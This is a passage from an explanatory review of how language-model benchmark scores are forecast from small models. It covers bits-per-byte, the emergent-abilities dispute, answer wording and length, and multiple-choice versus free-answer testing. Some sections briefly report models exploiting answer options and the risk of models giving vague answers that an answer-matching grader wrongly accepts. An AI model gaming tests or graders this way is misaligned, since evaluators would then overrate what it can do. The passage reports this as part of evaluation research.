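Truong and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the probabilities that models gave the correct option, rather than from whether their answers were right. They used the DataDecide models of Magnusson and colleagues, estimating difficulties with models trained on five text collections and testing the method with models trained on the other 20. The test was to predict which of two text collections would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. Each model answered 50 questions per benchmark.

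On MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the method did about as well as ordinary curve fitting on the probability of the correct option. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, but found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues explain that the questions in these last three benchmarks are too similar in difficulty to distinguish models. The small sample may also have contributed on HellaSwag, whose individual questions are noisy.

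The clearest gain is that testing takes far fewer questions. Fifty from each of ten benchmarks make 500, or 1.3% of the full set. (The paper's 99.9% reduction compares 50 questions with all ten benchmarks together.) Ability also carried over between related tests, so scores on ARC-Easy predicted the curve for ARC-Challenge. But the question difficulties have to be estimated from models' earlier answers, so models would have to answer a new benchmark's questions before the method could be used on it. The estimates also may not hold under a different prompt or scoring rule.

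### Where forecasts break down

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the most cited objection to all these methods. It reexamines the data of Gadre and colleagues, using all 46 tasks on which the models had been evaluated, not just the selected ones. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On some of the others, scores fell. On the rest, they rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

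The 39% figure doesn't measure how well the BPB method works, because Lourie and colleagues started from loss on general text rather than BPB on the gold answers. They also counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss turned the curve into a straight line. A sudden S-shaped rise therefore counts as irregular, although the second step of the BPB method is designed to fit that shape. Many tasks may also have been too hard for models of this size. Still, the count shows how much published successes depend on the choice of benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks because of noise, and Gadre and colleagues reported an average over the 17 tasks that already worked.

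Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appear in both that study and DataDecide, and three followed different trends in the two sets of models. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in DataDecide but not in the older data, where the test had fewer answer options. MMLU accuracy improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. BoolQ showed a trend only in the older data, which covered a wider range of losses. A curve one team established for a benchmark may therefore not hold for another team's version of it.

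Two of the critics were later more hopeful about the first step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often miss regular trends in small models because they have not tuned the models well enough. They found no visible trend in the loss with 4 training configurations per size but a precise one with 256, even for models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The study concerns loss on general text and does not forecast benchmark accuracy. They also warn that small errors still compound when the loss is extrapolated.

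*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. A learned predictor can handle curves that fall or stay flat, but its forecasts come with no explanation, which makes it harder to notice when a new model is too different from those the predictor was trained on.

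### Why the curve from BPB to accuracy can shift

BPB can fall without any change in accuracy when all the answer options become more probable, which shifts the curve that relates them. Suppose a developer adds exam-like text to the training data, which doubles the probability of every option, and every gold answer is 40 bytes long. BPB then falls by 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025, while accuracy without length adjustment stays the same. A model that had a BPB of 0.70 would now be at 0.675, and the invented S-curve from the beginning would forecast an accuracy of 66% instead of 62.5%, which is almost 4 points too high.

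Changing the tokenizer can have a similar effect, because it changes an untrained model's BPB. The second step can also shift when the probability of the distractors changes relative to that of the gold answer.

Training data can shift such relations, and the effect is clearest one step earlier, in the relation between loss on general text and BPB on the gold answers. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied this relation in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints and nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the same collection shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had little effect once they measured loss in bits per byte. Replacing a Llama model with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, also had little effect. Model size and training settings had hardly any.

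So a forecast that starts from general loss should stay within one data mixture. The text used to measure that loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same HellaSwag accuracy at the same loss. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models had much higher accuracy at the same loss. RedPajama contains far more code, so a C4 model probably has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code. BPB on the gold answers avoids this choice because the text comes from the benchmark.

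*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a more stable relation. It compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, at several model sizes. Across all runs, one curve related validation BPB to average accuracy on five benchmarks, and another related it to BPB on gold answers. This is consistent with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' findings if the runs shared most of their underlying text, as seems likely. Averaging over five benchmarks could also hide shifts in individual benchmarks.

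Loss can be a poor predictor of accuracy when models come from different families. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on web text and accuracy was only 0.36. A weighted loss on worked solutions to the benchmark questions did no better, at 0.33. A combination of many statistics computed on the same kind of solutions, such as how often the model's first choice matched the next token, reached 0.81. The models had also gone through different kinds of further training, so differences in their original data don't fully explain the low correlations.

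### What must stay fixed

A forecast stands on the assumption that the large model will lie on the same curves as the small ones. The studies suggest holding these things constant:

| Hold constant | Reason |
|---|---|
| Data mixture | It shifts the relation between general loss and answer BPB, and can shift the one between BPB and accuracy |
| Tokenizer | It changes the starting level of BPB |
| Learning-rate schedule and stage of training | Bhagia and colleagues matched the schedule and forecast only the first stage, before the switch to other data |
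| Tokens per parameter | Formulas based on compute alone need a fixed ratio |
| Prompt, answer options, length adjustment and questions | Each can change accuracy, and most can change BPB as well |

Developers often want a forecast to help them choose between data mixtures, which seems to break the first condition. They can get around this by training a separate set of small models on each mixture and fitting separate curves. Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3, then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture as a check. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, also used this method, choosing a mixture rich in web text for its predicted benchmark scores at full scale rather than its scores in small experiments.

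A developer can test a forecast by leaving out the largest of the small models, fitting both steps to the rest and predicting the missing one. They can then add that model back to the fit and check how much the forecast for the large model changes. Gadre and colleagues' forecast was almost perfect with one such model included and off by more than 10% without it. If the forecast changes by several points, the small models are still too far in size from the target, and the fix that takes the least compute is usually to train one more, larger model.

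## What a smooth curve does not show about ability

Researchers can forecast a benchmark score accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do. The same outputs can produce a smooth curve under one metric and a sudden jump under another, and researchers disagree about which better describes the model. Most of this debate has been about "emergent abilities".

### The dispute over emergent abilities

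*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. The paper collects published results in which scores stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then rose sharply. It argues that nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the metric. They kept the models' outputs fixed and scored them differently. Quanta Magazine reports that on addition problems, larger models got more of the digits right, with no sudden jump.

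The usual metric counts a sum as correct only if every digit is correct. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right, independently of the others:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

If digit accuracy climbs steadily, the share of correct sums stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

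A smoother metric isn't always a better one. Token edit distance, one of the metrics in this debate, is the number of tokens one would have to change to turn the model's output into the correct answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to a task in which models unscramble words. Edit distance improved with scale, then levelled off, while the share of fully correct answers showed the familiar jump. Edit distance also hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

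#### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, but scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

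Du and colleagues also measured MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability.

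Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the Brier scores in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. That paper used them to rescore four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues assume that the scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than a model that gives every option the same probability.

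The threshold at 2.2 is still weak evidence that knowledge appeared suddenly. On MMLU and C-Eval, a delay in learning to answer by letter could produce the same curve. GSM8K doesn't use letter answers, but Du and colleagues gave credit only for exactly correct final answers. So none of the four benchmarks rules out both the format and the metric as the cause. RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start, which counts against the format explanation. Du and colleagues think MMLU started later because its questions are harder.

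The same models' scores rose steadily from the beginning on TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions without answer options. The rank correlation between score and training loss was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.804 on MMLU. The models were therefore learning facts well before their MMLU scores moved, although not necessarily the facts that MMLU tests.

#### Differences between training runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation for the jumps. At a given model size, some training runs may learn a skill while others do not, with few results in between. This split remains under continuous metrics. As models get larger, the share of successful runs grows gradually. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but hardly any single model is close to that average.

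*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, finds that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability. But researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal states during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric and prompt. The same check makes sense for a claim that an ability grew gradually.

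### Knowledge, choice and usefulness

When people say that an ability grew gradually, they may mean that the model's knowledge grew gradually, that it became gradually better at selecting the right answer, or that it became gradually more useful. A smooth bits-per-byte (BPB) curve supports these claims to different degrees:

| Claim | Support from a smooth BPB curve | More direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
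| Knowledge grew gradually | Some, if changes in wording and style cannot explain the curve | Answers to open questions, and to the same question in several phrasings |
| Skill at selecting an answer grew gradually | None on its own | Margins and accuracy in the format of interest |
| Usefulness grew gradually | None on its own | Success on complete tasks |

The curve shows only that the exact text of the gold answer became more probable after the question. This would happen if the model were learning the relevant facts, but also if it were only learning how answers of this kind are usually written.

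To select the gold answer, a model must also assign it a higher probability than the distractors and, in the lettered format, name its letter.

A model's answer is often useful only if all of it is right. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers gains little from a model that gets 80% of the digits right, because about two in three of its five-digit sums will be wrong. For that person, the jump in fully correct answers is a real improvement, even if digit accuracy explains it. The smooth metric may predict the jump better, but it doesn't measure when the model becomes useful.

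### When the gold answer improves and accuracy falls

Suppose a benchmark asks for the capital of Kazakhstan. The gold answer is Astana, and one distractor is Almaty, the largest city and former capital. Both names have six bytes, so length does not affect their order. The other options stay far behind, and all the numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | Probability of Astana | Probability of Almaty | BPB of Astana | Bits per byte of Almaty | Mark |
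|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 1 |

Between the first two checkpoints, the model learns that the question calls for a well-known Kazakh city. This doubles the probability of Astana, so BPB improves, but Almaty appears in more of the training text and becomes five times as probable, so the model now answers incorrectly. By the third checkpoint, it has learned which of the two is the capital. If a tenth of the questions in a benchmark followed this pattern and results on the others did not change, accuracy would fall by ten points and then recover, while BPB on these questions would improve throughout.

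Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* that correct and incorrect answers become more probable together in real models. They tested checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. They measured the perplexity of the answer texts, which is lower when a text is more probable.

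On 12 tasks where accuracy rose gradually, the perplexity of correct and incorrect options fell together for most of training and diverged only near the end. On six tasks with sudden gains, accuracy rose steeply once the models' perplexity on general text dropped below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point. Xia and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves because the two perplexities diverge, and that the models do not generally learn to make incorrect options less probable.

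Larger models were better at predicting even random sequences of tokens. Xia and colleagues suggest that they adapt better to the preceding text, even when it is noise. Lower perplexity on an answer is therefore not evidence that a model treats it as true.

Both sides of the dispute over emergence can draw on this study. Du and colleagues take the late divergence as support for thresholds, and they argue that the perplexity of the correct option alone is the wrong measure for multiple choice. But Xia and colleagues also found that the tasks with sudden gains between finished models improved smoothly when they plotted intermediate checkpoints, so some jumps may be due to too few points on the curve.

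### Wording, length and alternative phrasings

A correct answer can usually be phrased in several ways, but a benchmark lists only one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that these phrasings compete for probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the benchmark lists "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

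The effect can be large even between similar phrases. In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, a bar closed because "it was 3 AM" or because "it was 3:30AM". The log-probabilities of these phrases are about −16 and −20, which makes the second about 55 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. When they instead measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each explanation, the log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

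BPB can therefore get worse while a model becomes more likely to give a correct answer. If the total probability of all correct phrasings rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but the listed phrasing's share of that total falls from a half to a quarter, the listed phrasing's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.15.

#### How much competition affects accuracy

To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability given the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in such as "because". With 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this raised accuracy on the cause-and-effect test COPA from 85.2% to 89.2%. They think raw probabilities do worse mainly because different phrasings of the same answer compete for probability.

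Their test of this explanation gave mixed results. They reversed the COPA questions so that the model scored the same text under every option, which removes the competition. If competition were the main problem, raw probabilities should have been clearly more accurate on the reversed questions. Across the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, accuracy rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of less than one point. In the largest model, it fell to 83.6%. Reversing the questions also made some less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

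*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes when competition from other phrasings cannot change the model's choice. Suppose the gold answer has a probability of 0.15, the best distractor 0.55 and the other two options 0.05 each. All texts outside the list share the remaining 0.20. Even if all of those texts were other phrasings of the gold answer, their combined probability with it would be only 0.35, and the model would still choose the distractor. Competition therefore cannot change whether this question is marked correct, but it still affects BPB, because every phrasing outside the list takes probability from the gold answer, regardless of the distractors' probabilities.

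#### Familiar text without the question

Holtzman and colleagues also ranked the options by their probability after the generic lead-in alone, without the question or story they belong to. On HellaSwag, which has four options, this gave the following accuracies:

| GPT-3 model | Accuracy without the story | Accuracy with the story, per token |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 31.1% | 41.4% |
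| 6.7 billion | 34.7% | 53.5% |
| 13 billion | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| 175 billion | 43.5% | 77.2% |

When models see only the HellaSwag endings and not the story, their score still rises smoothly with model size, by 12 points in total. The wrong endings are machine-written and often sound odd, so a better model can reject more of them on style alone. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy without the question stayed between 21% and 23%, so familiar wording does not help everywhere. Researchers can run the same check for BPB by plotting the gold answer's bits per byte without the question. If that curve falls as fast as the curve with the question, the improvement probably comes from the style of the answers.

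#### Length

Dividing by length makes long and short answers comparable in cost, but not in how much knowledge each byte tests. Suppose the decisive word in an answer has 12 bytes and costs 6 bits. In one question it is the whole answer. In another, 48 bytes of ordinary explanation follow it, at 0.3 bits per byte. If the model learns the fact, so that the word costs only 1 bit, BPB changes as follows:

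| Answer | BPB before | BPB after learning the fact | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bytes | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 60 bytes | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Learning the fact lowers bits per byte five times as much in the short answer as in the long one. In the long answer, the model could improve almost as much without learning the fact, by predicting the explanation at 0.2 bits per byte instead of 0.3.

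A team in the early-training competition found a related effect when it grouped questions by token count. Accuracy was higher on longer questions than on shorter ones in MMLU, but lower in MMLU-Pro. The length-adjusted log-likelihood put the groups in the same order on both benchmarks, so it evidently reflected something about length that had little to do with whether the model chose correctly.

### Likelihood scores in the early-training competition

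The same team, Shaikespear, provides a counterexample to the idea that a continuous metric always gives a cleaner curve. Its metric was the log-likelihood of the gold answer divided by the answer's length, which is BPB with the opposite sign and possibly other units. TII's retrospective gives the results for MMLU-Pro in the direct-answer format:

| Metric | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Separation of data mixtures | Total |
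|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Log-likelihood ÷ length | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The difference in signal quality is the most informative because, unlike the separation of data mixtures, signal quality does not depend on the units of the scores. The team did not establish why the likelihood curve was less regular, but a few very improbable answers or a shift in style could have disturbed the average.

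This result covers one benchmark and a small set of models, so it does not overturn the gains that Heineman and colleagues found with BPB on most of their 30 benchmarks. They also tested whether a metric separates models clearly, while the competition rewarded steady progress within each training run, and a metric can do well on one of these criteria but badly on the other.

#### Bringing the distractors back

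Two other teams used continuous metrics that include the distractors:

```
Morai: score = log P(gold answer) − average of log P(each distractor)
Noor:  score = log P(gold answer) − log P(best distractor)
```

Noor's score is the margin without length adjustment. Morai's score compares the gold answer with the average of the distractors, so it can be positive even when the model is wrong. For example, if the gold answer has a probability of 0.20 and the distractors have 0.50, 0.001 and 0.001, Noor's score is −0.9, but Morai's is +3.2 because the two improbable distractors lower the average log-probability so much. Morai's team also tried using the most probable distractor instead of the average but found the average more stable.

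Noor's *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation* reports much smoother curves with the margin than with accuracy. The margin also measures answer selection better than BPB does, because it falls if a distractor gains probability faster than the gold answer.

#### Keeping only the questions that improve

Both teams also removed questions. Morai calculated how much the probability of each gold answer rose between the first and last checkpoint, averaged this over six models and kept the top half. Noor first selected scientific questions, partly using a language model, and then kept only those whose margin trended upward.

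Selecting questions this way makes the average curve rise even if the models have learned nothing, so a smooth, rising curve on the selected questions is not evidence of learning. Suppose the scores on 1,000 questions change only at random between two checkpoints, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The 500 questions with the largest increases will show an average gain of about 0.08.

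Morai's total score was 0.72 with the new metric alone, about the same as the baseline for direct-answer MMLU, and 0.80 after filtering the questions. Part of that gain may be circular, because the competition measured signal quality on the same early checkpoints that participants could use for filtering. The separation of data mixtures also rose, from 0.4 to 0.6. This is better evidence that the filter kept useful questions, because Morai did not select them for that separation.

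A fair test would use one set of models to choose the questions and another, preferably trained on different data, to draw the curve. Even then, the filtered benchmark would leave out questions that models fail to learn, and Morai's filter tended to remove questions with long answers. Such a benchmark may help developers compare early checkpoints, but it would exaggerate how steadily models learn the subject as a whole.

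### Models that reason before answering

Finished models usually write before they answer, and many now work through a problem at length. BPB on the gold answer skips this step. It measures the probability of the answer immediately after the question, while a user receives an answer that depends on the reasoning in between:

```
P(answer) = sum, over all possible reasoning texts r, of
            P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)
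```

A model may give "408" a very low probability directly after "What is 17 × 24?" and still get the right result almost every time when it writes out the steps. There are far too many possible reasoning texts to add up their probabilities, so evaluators sample responses and count how many are correct. This works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, without which BPB cannot be calculated. A model trained for conversation may also give the bare gold answer little probability because it is more likely to begin with a full sentence.

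#### Comparing free answers with multiple choice

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how well different methods identify the questions a model can answer freely. They used the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the finished model Qwen2.5-7B. A program checked the model's free answers by fixed rules, and this was the standard for comparison. In answer matching, a second model compares the free answer with the correct one. The table gives Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

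| Method | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|
| Direct-answer accuracy | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with the options shown | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the free answer without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

Direct-answer accuracy barely predicted which problems this model would solve. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this is because the method leaves no room for reasoning. The result concerns individual questions, one finished model and a subject where written steps matter a lot. It is consistent with the finding that direct-answer scores can help choose between base models, but it is a strong reason not to use them to measure what a finished model can solve.

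When the options were shown, 85% of the disagreements were cases where the model chose correctly but could not produce the answer freely. This may be partly because the options themselves contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. This shows that the clues exist, but it does not prove that other models use them when they also see the question.

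People then graded free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that did the answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points across models and changed the model rankings on both benchmarks. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the tested models wrote longer responses when given options.

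The method does not suit every question. More than half of the original questions were too vague without their options or had several correct answers, and removing them left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities.

#### A gap that grows with model size

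*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared multiple-choice and free-response answers from 25 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. The gap was larger for models trained to reason. Small models often did worse with options, apparently because difficult distractors misled them.

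Some gap is to be expected, because a model that cannot solve a four-option question can still guess. Raman and colleagues therefore calculated what the free-answer score would be with random guessing added:

```
adjusted score = 0.75 × free-answer accuracy + 0.25
```

A model that scores 60% on free answers would score 70% this way. When given the options, reasoning models still tended to score higher than this adjustment predicts.

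To test whether the models were using the options to reach their answers, Raman and colleagues had them reason before seeing the options. They counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the later choice was right. Even with this generous rule, the three largest models without special training in reasoning did better when they saw the options from the start. Multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-answer performance when the models could reason only before seeing the options.

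The study includes only questions whose free answers a program could extract and check. Its large and small models often come from different families, so size may not be the only cause of the growing gap. But if larger models do gain more from seeing the options, a multiple-choice scaling curve will rise more steeply than a curve of free answers to the same questions. The multiple-choice curve would then exaggerate how much larger models improve at tasks without options.

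### Suitable uses of bits-per-byte

BPB is best suited to comparing base models during development. A developer can use it to choose between training data or settings when the models share a tokenizer and are too small for accuracy to be informative. It can also show that a training run is going wrong before accuracy changes. For these uses, a consistent difference between similar models matters more than the exact relation between BPB and usefulness. Plotting the best distractor's BPB on the same chart reveals cases like Astana and Almaty.

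BPB cannot support claims about what a deployed system can do, such as how often it gives correct medical information or completes a programming task. A smooth BPB curve also does not rule out a sudden improvement on such tasks. Measuring these abilities requires testing the system as it will be used, with its normal instructions, reasoning and tools. For questions with short, unique answers, answer matching is a practical choice. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside it, since a model that does well only under answer matching may have learned to produce wrong answers that the matcher accepts.
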